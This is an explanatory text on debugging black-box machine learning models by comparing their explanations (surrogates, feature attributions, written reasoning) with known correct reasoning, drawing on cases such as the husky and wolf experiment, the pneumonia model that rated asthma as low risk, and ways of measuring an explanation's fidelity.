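# Finding a black-box model's errors by comparing its explanation with known correct reasoning

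## Two ways a model and its explanation can disagree

In explanation-based debugging, a person looks for errors in a machine learning model by comparing an explanation of its outputs with what people already know about the task. If a model for diagnosing flu turns out to depend on the patient's record number, a doctor can see that something is wrong without knowing how the model works inside. The usual check, measuring the model's accuracy on examples held back from training, can miss such a fault because those examples often contain the same accidental pattern as the training data. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, motivate debugging with explanations on the grounds that common performance scores do not capture faults of the "right for the wrong reasons" kind.

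A conflict between an explanation and what people believe doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the explanation may be inaccurate or the belief may be false.

### The basic terms, with eight patients

A black box is a model whose computation a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two ways for this to happen: the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it is proprietary. An explanation is any account of why the model gave its output. It may be a simpler model, a ranking of the inputs or a piece of written reasoning. (Rudin uses the word more narrowly, for a separate model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour, and would rather people stopped calling such approximations explanations at all.)

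An imaginary clinic uses a black-box model that takes three facts about a patient and outputs "flu" or "no flu". One of the facts is whether the patient's record number starts with 9, which happened to correlate with having flu in the training data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a real case in which the patient ID correlated heavily with the class to be predicted, in both the training and validation data.

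| Patient | Fever | Cough | Number starts with 9 | Has flu | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | flu | flu |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | flu | flu |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | flu | flu |
| D | yes | yes | no | yes | flu | no flu |
| E | yes | no | no | yes | no flu | no flu |
| F | no | yes | no | no | no flu | no flu |
| G | no | no | no | no | no flu | no flu |
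| H | no | no | no | no | no flu | no flu |

Suppose the black box outputs "flu" whenever the number starts with 9 or the patient has both a fever and a cough. The clinic does not know this and sees only the outputs, which are right for six of the eight patients.

The last column comes from a surrogate model, a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce the black box's outputs rather than the true diagnoses. This one has a single rule, which predicts flu if the number starts with 9. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes the general procedure, in which a decision tree, a set of rules or a linear model approximates a complex model.

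Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the black box does, whether or not the black box is right. For a surrogate it has the same form as accuracy, with the black box in the place of the truth, or as "oracle", in the word of Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate and $y_i$ for the true diagnosis of patient $i$ among $n$ patients, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

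$$\text{accuracy of } f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity of } g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

The black box is 75% accurate. The surrogate differs from it only on patient D, so its fidelity is 87.5%. Both models are wrong about patient C, but their agreement still raises the surrogate's fidelity, because a faithful explanation has to reproduce the black box's mistakes.

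A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. One crude method is to change each input alone and score it 1 if the output changes and 0 if it does not. This gives fever 0, cough 0 and record number 1 for patient B, and fever 1, cough 1 and record number 0 for patient D. The surrogate's rule covers the whole model (a global explanation, in the terms of Du and colleagues), whereas an attribution covers a single output (a local explanation).

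*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) also defines fidelity as agreement with the model's predictions, but other definitions exist. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one that requires the model's internal computation to pass through the explanation, and another that requires the model's score to fall when what the explanation picks out is removed. An explanation can meet one definition and fail another. For example, a surrogate may match every output of a black box while using different inputs.

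### Answer conflicts and reason conflicts

Before an explanation can be compared with correct reasoning, someone who knows the task has to write down that reasoning, called the reference reasoning. For the clinic, the reference reasoning might be that fever and cough are evidence of flu and the record number is irrelevant.

An answer conflict occurs when the explanation, followed to its conclusion, gives a different answer from the black box. For Patient D, for example, the surrogate's rule leads to "no flu", but the black box outputs "flu". A program can find these conflicts in thousands of cases by comparing two columns of answers, without any medical knowledge. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds on this idea by converting each explanation into a predictor and measuring the gap between it and the black box.

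A reason conflict occurs when the reasons in an explanation contradict the reference reasoning. In Patient B's case, for example, the attribution assigns all the weight to the record number. The surrogate and the black box both give the correct answer for B, so comparing answers would not reveal the conflict.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a standard text classifier that gave right answers for bad reasons. It separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. But explanations of single outputs listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, 819 of each, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance.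 A version trained after people had removed many of these features scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have selected the model that did worse on the web pages.

A model can also give a wrong answer for a sound reason, and a search for bad reasons would miss such an error. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the output of Google's Inception network, an image classifier, for a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24, and the explanation for "electric guitar" picked out the fretboard, which is good evidence for a guitar but does not show which kind. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) examined the wrong labels of language models that also had to retrieve the passages supporting a label.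 On two of its datasets, the models had most often found the evidence that human annotators marked but drawn the wrong label from it.

So a model's reasons and its answer need separate scores. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of language models that also process images, sorts each case into one of four groups: both correct, only the written reasons wrong, only the prediction wrong, or both wrong. The reasons count as valid if they fit the image and support the model's decision, even if that decision is wrong. Training on reasoning cut the share of cases with both wrong from 21.8% to 5.9%. But the gap between how often correct and incorrect predictions came with valid reasons varied across the underlying models, and the study concludes that valid reasons and correct predictions are not always strongly aligned.

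### Four causes of a conflict

When a conflict turns up, four things may lie behind it:

- the model is faulty;
- the explanation misreports the model;
- the reference reasoning is mistaken or too narrow;
- the conflict is real but too small to matter.

The debugging method is to tell these four cases apart. A reason conflict in a printed explanation looks much the same in all four, but the model needs repair only in the first.

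With patient C, the model itself is at fault. C has a cough but no flu, and the black box outputs "flu" because of the record number. It also relied on the record number for patient B, but its output there was correct. The newsgroup classifier is a full-scale example of the same fault. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 57.3% on new pages, which is strong evidence that the fault was in the classifier and not merely in its explanation.

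For patient D, the explanation is at fault. The black box correctly outputs "flu" because of fever and cough, but the surrogate has no rule for that. The crude attribution method also fails, on patient A. Changing any single input leaves A's output at "flu", because either the record number or the pair of symptoms is enough to produce it. Every input therefore gets a score of 0. An auditor who took these scores at face value would conclude that the output depended on none of the inputs.

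Rudin's example of a misreporting explanation concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to the score, found that the surrogate depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with those two factors. A surrogate can use race in place of them and still reproduce the scores fairly well. She argues that the surrogate's use of race therefore could not establish that COMPAS depends on race in this further way, but she does not rule it out.

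Simple coding mistakes have the same effect. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compared several explanation methods, including LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME's software stores its results under keys, and reading the first key, the obvious choice, reversed the sign of every local explanation, so inputs that raised the black box's output appeared to lower it. The researchers caught this during development. They now run LIME on a black box whose output is known to increase with one input, and check that the sign for that input is positive.

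An explanation can also be correct where it applies but mislead a reader who extends it to other inputs. Ribeiro's dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes the output towards positive. A reader who assumes "not" has the same effect in a sentence with "not good" will expect the wrong output, and the resulting answer conflict is not evidence about the model's quality. When participants in his user study felt able to predict a model's output on new cases, they were right 75% of the time with LIME's explanations and 67% without any. With explanations in the form of rules that specify when they apply, they were right over 97% of the time but made predictions less often.

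The rate of misreporting depends on the explainer, but it can be nontrivial even with a strong one. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used a language model to audit models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, and 15% of the checkable problems the language model reported did not exist.

The reference reasoning can also be wrong. Suppose the clinic gives numbers starting with 9 to residents of a nursing home, and the home has an outbreak. The number is then informative about exposure, and the sentence "the record number counts for nothing" needs correcting, at least until the outbreak ends, when the model will go wrong. This problem is common with image classifiers, since the background is often informative. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out that humans also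 use context to become more confident in a decision. A reference that counts only the object itself would therefore classify human vision as faulty too. In medicine, Liu and Yang found that 11% of the relationships the auditing model had flagged as unexpected held up in later patients, against 6% for random pairs of variables. Most of the flagged relationships were noise, but an auditor cannot treat every one as an error.

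The remaining conflicts are real but do not matter. For images, Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish harmful spurious features from harmless ones. They call a feature spurious if it often occurs with a class without implying it, and the classifier still treats it as a sign of the class. The feature is harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, output "hummingbird" for pictures of a bird feeder with no hummingbird. A background that only slightly raises the probability of a correct answer does not meet this criterion. Models of tabular data can have very many such small effects. Of the checkable problems in Liu and Yang's audits, 60% failed a check against the audited model's average behaviour, and most of those were real but small steps in the model's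 output. Whether an effect is too small to matter is a judgement about how the model is used, and a step that is harmless in a film recommender may not be harmless in a dosing tool.

Rudin objects to explaining black-box models because, with a separate explanation, "we must troubleshoot two models rather than one". She would prefer a model that people can understand from the start. Her objection is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has to audit a black box already in use. Since the explanation can also be wrong, it needs its own check before anyone blames the model.

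### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a fault is an example of a reason conflict from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, using image features from the Inception network. They chose the 20 training images by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

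According to the paper, the researchers trained the classifier badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Later accounts tend to omit this. Guidotti and colleagues, for instance, list the classifier among those that resulted from "an accidental artifact in the training data".

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight of them, but it classified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students answered questions about whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME and answered the same questions.

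For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. This surrogate model approximates the classifier only for images close to the original, and its weights serve as a feature attribution. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation. For the misclassified husky, the patches that counted towards "wolf" were snow.

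Three evaluators independently judged whether each student's answer named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using, and the majority judgment decided each case.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Thirteen more students named the snow, and seven fewer trusted the classifier. Nobody needed a written reference to see the conflict, since everyone knows that the ground under an animal does not determine its species. Comparing answers would not have helped, because treating snow as evidence for "wolf" leads to the same output that the classifier gave.

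The result is encouraging but limited. The paper acknowledges that its sample is small. The students knew about spurious correlations, and 12 of them had identified the snow from the ten photographs alone, two of which made it almost obvious. No separate group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The fault was also very simple, since one visible feature determined nearly every output. Later studies of other faults and explanations have had less favourable results.

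The experiment also spared its participants the hardest part of the job. The researchers had put the fault there themselves and had watched the outputs follow the snow on 60 other images, so the other three causes were out of the question before any student saw an explanation. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such assurance, and has to work in this order:

1. State the reasoning: write down how a correct answer comes about, before seeing any explanation.
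2. Check the explanation: find out whether it describes the model.
3. Test the conflict: change the input in question and watch the model's own outputs.
4. Weigh the conflict by the model's accuracy: it means one thing in a model that is almost always right and another in a model that is right three times in four.

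## Writing down the correct reasoning first

An explanation describes only what a model does, so an auditor needs another source of knowledge about what the model should do. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) develops this point into a formal argument about when explanations can help people find errors.

### Why an explanation needs outside knowledge

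The argument uses three functions: $f$ gives the true label of every input $x$, $g$ is the black box, and $z$ marks the black box's errors. (The letters differ from those in the fidelity formula, where $f$ stood for the black box.)

$$z(x) = \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq g(x)]$$

An auditor wants to know $z$, which depends on both $f$ and $g$, but explanation methods generally use only $g$. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs and never uses the true labels.

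Suppose two clinics use the same flu model. In the first, the record number means nothing, and patient C, who has a cough but no fever, does not have flu. In the second, numbers starting with 9 belong to a nursing home with an outbreak, and patient C does have flu. In both clinics, the model outputs "flu" for C and the attribution puts all the weight on the record number. The explanations are identical, although the output is wrong in the first clinic and right in the second. Only someone who knows what the record numbers mean can tell which output is wrong.

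Chen and colleagues prove the general version with causal diagrams, which show how quantities depend on one another. An explanation can help a person predict the model's output for a case when they cannot see it, but once they can, an explanation derived only from $g$ adds nothing to what they know about the true label or the error. Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. When an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string to the sports category, but not whether it should.

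The proof assumes that:

- the explanation uses no true labels;
- the model's output is the best answer the model can give, so the explanation cannot contain a better one;
- the case is independent of the training data;
- the person makes rational use of whatever information they have, so the result is an upper limit on what an explanation can achieve.

These assumptions can fail. A language model would break the assumption about best answers if it worked out the right answer in its written reasoning and then printed a different one. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend dropping the restriction on true labels. An explanation could then include, for instance, the fact that the model is 90% accurate whenever a certain word is important to its output.

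The outside knowledge needed to find errors can be about the model's track record rather than the task, as it is when we use confidence scores. A classifier's probability comes from $g$ alone, and an output with a probability of 51% is usually more likely to be wrong than one with 99%. But this holds only if the model's probabilities track its errors, and to know that, someone must have compared them with true labels.

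When people already know the right answer, as in recognising objects, they can tell whether the model's output is wrong without an explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations help with debugging because it concerns the cases nobody has looked at. A developer who learns that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" can predict errors in thousands of unread texts, and can judge how far the fault extends and whether it is worth repairing.

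### An experiment with invented predictions

Chen and colleagues also studied how people use their own knowledge when they see an explanation, though they note that the experiment does not test the theorems directly. They recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and asked each to judge whether eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The profiles gave only age and education. Half described someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and half someone aged 46 to 49 with a middle-school education. A supposed AI model gave a prediction for each profile and highlighted either age or education as its reason. The researchers made up the predictions and reasons so they could vary them separately.

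For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the names "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names. Half of the eight predictions went against what education would suggest, so someone who ignored the AI and judged by education alone would have agreed with 50%. Participants seem to have relied on relevant knowledge when they had it, and were more inclined to follow the model when they had none.

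Before the task, 70 of the 136 had said that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. Their answers show how the stated reason affected agreement:

| Prediction | Highlighted reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Education | 22.1% |

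The big drop in agreement between the upper and lower halves of the table is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because participants who ignored the explanations would also have rejected the predictions in the lower half. It is fairer to compare rows with the same predictions but different reasons. In the top two rows, agreement was about 7 percentage points lower when the AI gave age as its reason (p = 0.017). Most of that difference came from the profiles with a master's degree. For these, 60 of the 70 participants accepted a high income when the reason was education, and 52 did when the reason was the person's age, which was under 27. Agreement differed by about 3 points between the bottom two rows, but each reason there conflicted with one of the stated beliefs (age matters less than education, and a master's degree does not point to a low income), so that comparison is not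 between a good reason and a bad one.

So a bad reason made some people reject a prediction they would otherwise have accepted, but most accepted it anyway. Accepting it is sensible if the task is to guess an income, but an auditor who does the same will miss reason conflicts. The experiment also measured only agreement with invented predictions, so it cannot show whether the people who objected would have caught real errors.

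### Turning knowledge into checks

The participants had stated their beliefs minutes earlier and still let most of the bad reasons pass. An auditor can guard against this by turning each belief into a check with a definite pass mark, so that a program or a second person would reach the same verdict. Chen and colleagues distinguish two things a person can judge in an explanation: relevance (does the model use the right information?) and mechanism (does it use the information in the right way?). In practice, four kinds of check cover most of this:

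- **The direction of an effect.** Adding a fever must not change the flu model's output from "flu" to "no flu".
- **Inputs that must not matter.** Two patients who differ only in their record number must get the same output.
- **Changes that must leave the output alone.** A slightly brighter photograph of a husky is still a photograph of a husky.
- **Steps that must follow from each other.** Written reasoning that finds neither fever nor cough must not conclude that the patient has flu because of the symptoms.

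Take a pair of models for stroke patients, like those that Liu and Yang audited. One predicts the risk of death within six months, and the other the risk of death or dependency (needing other people's help with daily life) at six months. An auditor might write these three checks:

| Check | Passes if | An explanation conflicts with it if |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a patient's age by ten years and change nothing else | The predicted risk of death does not fall | A surrogate subtracts risk for older patients |
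| Raise systolic blood pressure by 2 mmHg and change nothing else | The predicted risk moves by less than one percentage point | A surrogate contains a rule such as "above 163, add 15 points" |
| Enter the same patient into both models | The risk of death is no higher than the risk of death or dependency | The surrogates of the two models give the opposite order for some patient |

The limits of 2 mmHg and one percentage point are judgement calls, and a doctor should help to set them. The last check needs no medical judgement, because everyone who has died also counts as "dead or dependent". But the two models are trained separately, so their predictions can contradict this. If the check fails, at least one prediction must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

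The exact wording of a rule matters. A rule that risk must rise with blood pressure would be false, since both low and high pressures went with worse outcomes in this stroke trial. A rule that risk must rise with every year of age would be stronger than the evidence supports. In the pneumonia model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built for *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, risk levelled off after about 85, and they could not tell whether this was real or something the model had failed to learn.

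The auditor also has to know how the data record each input. In the same pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A check that risk is lowest at a normal heart rate would have tested the model in a range with no data.

### How much a conflict is worth

Some references are much safer than others. From strongest to weakest:

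| Reference | Example | What a conflict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or definition | The risk of death cannot exceed the risk of death or dependency | The explanation or the model is wrong |
| Physical law | A chemical process cannot yield more mass than goes in | Nearly the same, once the auditor has checked the units and that the law applies |
| Established finding | Older stroke patients are more likely to die | Strong evidence of a fault, if the finding holds for these patients and this use |
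| Expert expectation | Risk should not jump at one particular blood pressure | A reason to investigate |

Simple arithmetic shows why the grade matters. Suppose the explanation is accurate and the conflict concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether age raises the risk. Then exactly one of the two, the model or the reference, is wrong. Let $r$ be the probability that the reference is right, and suppose the auditor gives the model even odds, independently of the reference. Then

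$$P(\text{model wrong} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}r}{\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)} = r$$

When a model's explanation conflicts with a reference that is right 99 times in 100, the model is almost certainly at fault, but if the reference is a hunch that is right 6 times in 10, the odds that the model is at fault are only 3 to 2. Those odds assume that the model was as likely to be right as wrong before the comparison. A model with a good record is more likely to be right, so a conflict with a hunch is even less likely to mean that the model is wrong.

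Liu and Yang's results support treating established findings as strong references. All 17 established relationships in their comparison held in later patients, although the true rate could be as low as 82% because the sample is so small. Most of the relationships that the auditing language model had flagged as unexpected did not hold, though some of them may be real but too weak to show up clearly in the later data.

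### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as low risk

Even a strong reference can mislead if it omits the model's purpose. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana and colleagues recount, the most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

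Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the rule contradicted an established finding. When the researchers asked about it, the doctors thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives their reasoning. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them immediately, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment was so effective that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient.

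Here the explanation was accurate, since the rules were the model itself. The data supported the rule, and the doctors also had good reason to call asthma dangerous. The conflict arose because the model and the doctors were answering different questions:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad \text{versus} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

The model estimated each patient's risk of death under the usual treatment, but the decision about whom to admit depends on the risk if the patient is sent home. In an invented example, 5% of asthma patients die under the usual intensive treatment, 30% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with the asthma patients, who most needed to stay. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the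 test data had received the same intensive treatment.

"Asthma raises the risk of death from pneumonia" is an incomplete reference because it leaves out how the model will be used. A better version is: "This model will help to decide whom to admit. Its output should reflect the risk without hospital treatment, so a history of asthma must not lower it." Caruana points out that an insurer who wanted to forecast deaths and costs under existing care would be right to use the pattern linking asthma to lower risk, so whether the model's asthma rule counts as an error depends on what the model is for.

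The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team knew of ways to fix the asthma problem but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct the pattern by changing a single weight.

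Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before changing the model. An auditor should therefore write the check for a whole group of inputs. If a model decides who gets faster or more intensive care, any condition that already gets patients such care must not lower their predicted risk.

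Caruana warns that deleting the suspect variables doesn't solve the problem, and he recommends keeping them in a model that people can read and edit. One likely reason is that other inputs carry some of the same information. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, for example, and a model retrained without the asthma variable could learn part of the pattern from that.

### When the model knows something the experts do not

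An auditor who treats every surprise as a fault will sometimes change a model that was right. Du and colleagues present the asthma rule as an example of knowledge discovery, since it turned out to be true and had a medical explanation. That is fair as far as treatment goes, because the rule revealed that intensive care was working well for these patients, but it is still a bad rule for deciding whom to admit.

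Chen and colleagues first mention "Chicago" as a word that obviously should not count when a model detects fake hotel reviews, and soon afterwards as a surprising but correct signal. The fake reviews in the data came from crowdworkers writing about Chicago hotels. People who invent a text also tend to leave out specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. So the word's link to fake reviews is partly an accident of the data and partly a result of how people make things up. In reviews of Boston hotels the word would be useless, but a lack of local detail might still help to identify fakes.

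The doctors' explanation of the asthma pattern may not be complete either. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were critically ill, so a difference in who reached intensive care is a less convincing explanation for this gap. But these are raw death rates, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as age.

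Evidence from COVID-19 on whether asthma raises the risk of death is mixed. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found that patients in Spain with asthma had 22% lower odds of death than those without it. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* found no clear difference across seven studies. These papers don't settle the question for pneumonia in general, and even a real protective effect among hospital patients would not show that it is safe to send people with asthma home. But they suggest that "asthma raises the risk" belongs with the established findings that may need revising, which are much less certain than proofs and definitions.

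To separate a discovery from a fault, an auditor can ask whether the pattern holds in data from another place or time, whether anyone can explain it in a way that leads to further predictions, and whether it would still hold once people act on the model's output. The asthma rule fails the last test, because sending asthma patients home would remove the treatment that kept them alive.

### Why the checks come before the explanation

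People are good at finding reasons for a result they have already seen. The age curve in the 2015 pneumonia model had small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance, and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They say these are guesses, that the jump at 86 may be an artefact of the model, and that training on another sample could help to settle it. A less careful auditor might have accepted the plausible explanations without testing them. A check written in advance, such as "no sudden jumps with age", would mark both jumps as conflicts until someone had tested them.

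Reading the explanation first can also change the reference. Chen and colleagues' diagrams include an arrow from the explanation to the person's intuitions, because an explanation brings some knowledge to mind and can teach new ideas. This helps people make discoveries, but it undermines a comparison that needs a reference independent of the explanation. An auditor who has just seen that a model relies heavily on blood pressure may start to think that blood pressure deserves that weight, and write a reference that the model is bound to match.

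Fixing the rules in advance also makes it harder to ignore an unwelcome result. Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules before running any audit and expected at most 10% of the reported problems to fail their check. Far more failed. They reported this result and disclosed that they had added their more lenient sorting of the failures afterwards.

A list written in advance can't include a check for a spurious signal nobody thought of. An explanation may remind a doctor of a real problem missing from the list, and the auditor should not ignore it. The auditor can put such additions on a second list, marked as written after seeing the explanation, and test them on cases other than the ones that prompted them.

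## Checking that the explanation describes the model

An auditor can't conclude anything about the black box from a conflict between its explanation and the reference reasoning, or from the lack of one, before measuring the explanation's fidelity. This applies to every kind of explanation, including a language model's written account of its own reasoning. Suppose an analyst at the flu clinic fits a surrogate to another hospital's model by mistake. The surrogate lowers the risk of flu for patients with a fever, which contradicts the reference reasoning. The clinic then spends a week looking for the fault in its own black box, although the conflict has nothing to do with that model. A surrogate that fits the right model badly causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The surrogate's own mistakes show up as conflicts, and it can also pass every check when the black box would fail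 them.

### Three ways to measure fidelity

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box give the same answer. It was 87.5% for the eight patients. A useless surrogate can score high on this measure. If the black box outputs "no flu" for 95% of patients, a surrogate that outputs "no flu" for everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare any agreement rate with the rate for a surrogate that always gives the same answer.

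Many black boxes output a score, such as a 70% risk of flu, and the label only records which side of a cut-off the score falls on. For scores, the usual measure is R-squared. With $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate and $\bar{f}$ for the black box's average score,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

An R-squared of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every black-box score, and 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average score. A negative value means that it does worse. Suppose the black box gives four patients risks of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the surrogate gives them 45%, 45%, 55% and 55%. With a cut-off of 50%, the two models give all four patients the same labels, but R-squared is only 0.26.

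The right measure of how closely a surrogate matches the black box depends on the check. One check on the stroke models required that a rise of 2 mmHg in blood pressure change the predicted risk by less than one percentage point. Agreement on labels doesn't show whether a surrogate is accurate enough for this check, and even a high R-squared may not be enough. If the black box's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.98 is still typically off by almost 3 points, so a 2-point jump in the surrogate's prediction could easily be the surrogate's error rather than the black box's behavior.

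The third measure is agreement near the case in question. LIME's surrogates describe only the surroundings of one input, so it makes no sense to test them on all patients. The auditor makes altered copies $z_i$ of the input $x$, gives each a weight $\pi_x(z_i)$ that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and calculates the weighted error:

$$\text{local error at } x = \frac{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,(f(z_i) - g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)}$$

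Someone has to choose how quickly the weights shrink. A surrogate that is accurate very close to the patient may fail a little further out, so the copies should cover the change that the check describes. If the check concerns ten extra years of age, a surrogate that is accurate only within one year is not enough.

The auditor should compute all three measures on cases not used to fit the explanation, because a surrogate with enough rules can memorise the outputs it was fitted to.

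### How 90% agreement can hide a failure

An average over all patients can look good while the surrogate fails for the patients under suspicion. Suppose the clinic tests its surrogate on 1,000 new patients because someone suspects that the black box mishandles record numbers starting with 9:

| Patients | Number of patients | Surrogate agrees with black box | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number starts with 9 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
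| All others | 900 | 870 | 97% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The surrogate is 90% faithful overall but wrong about seven in ten of the patients who matter. This is a natural way for surrogates to fail, because a short list of rules has to leave something out, and fitting it for overall agreement tends to leave out rare cases.

If overall agreement is $F$ and the subgroup makes up a share $s$ of all cases, the worst possible agreement within the subgroup is

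$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-F}{s}\right)$$

If the explanation agrees with the model on 90% of patients, it must agree on at least 80% of any subgroup containing half the patients, and on at least 50% of any subgroup containing a fifth. A subgroup containing a tenth could have no agreement, because all the disagreements could fall inside it. Guaranteeing 90% agreement in a subgroup of that size would require 99% agreement overall.

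Measuring agreement in the subgroup directly is easier. The written checks already specify the groups, such as patients with asthma or over 85. Small groups are still a problem. To be 95% confident that agreement in a group exceeds 90%, an auditor needs at least 29 patients from it, even if there are no disagreements.

### Rudin's argument against explanations

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong," however well their accuracy is measured. An explanation that matched the black box completely would be equal to it, and people could use the explanation instead. Any separate explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Because nobody knows which 10%, nobody can trust a given explanation, or trust the black box because of it. This is why she complains about having two models to troubleshoot, the black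 box and its explanation.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a surrogate meant to reproduce all of a complicated model, but not for narrower statements. For example, "Changing the record number never changes the output" can be exactly true of a black box, even though that sentence couldn't replace the black box. The claim also matters less when a model is secret rather than complicated. An exact copy would in principle make the original unnecessary, but it would be very useful to an auditor, and the owner would probably keep selling the original.

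Rudin's conclusion about trust depends on what people do with the explanations. If a hospital prints a reason beside each prediction and doctors act on it, one false reason in ten is a serious defect. In debugging, an explanation arguably only has to supply a lead, which the auditor then tests on the black box. A false lead wastes some time but doesn't cause the auditor to report an error that the model doesn't make. Rudin comes close to conceding this when she discusses a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment. She says the problem would not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

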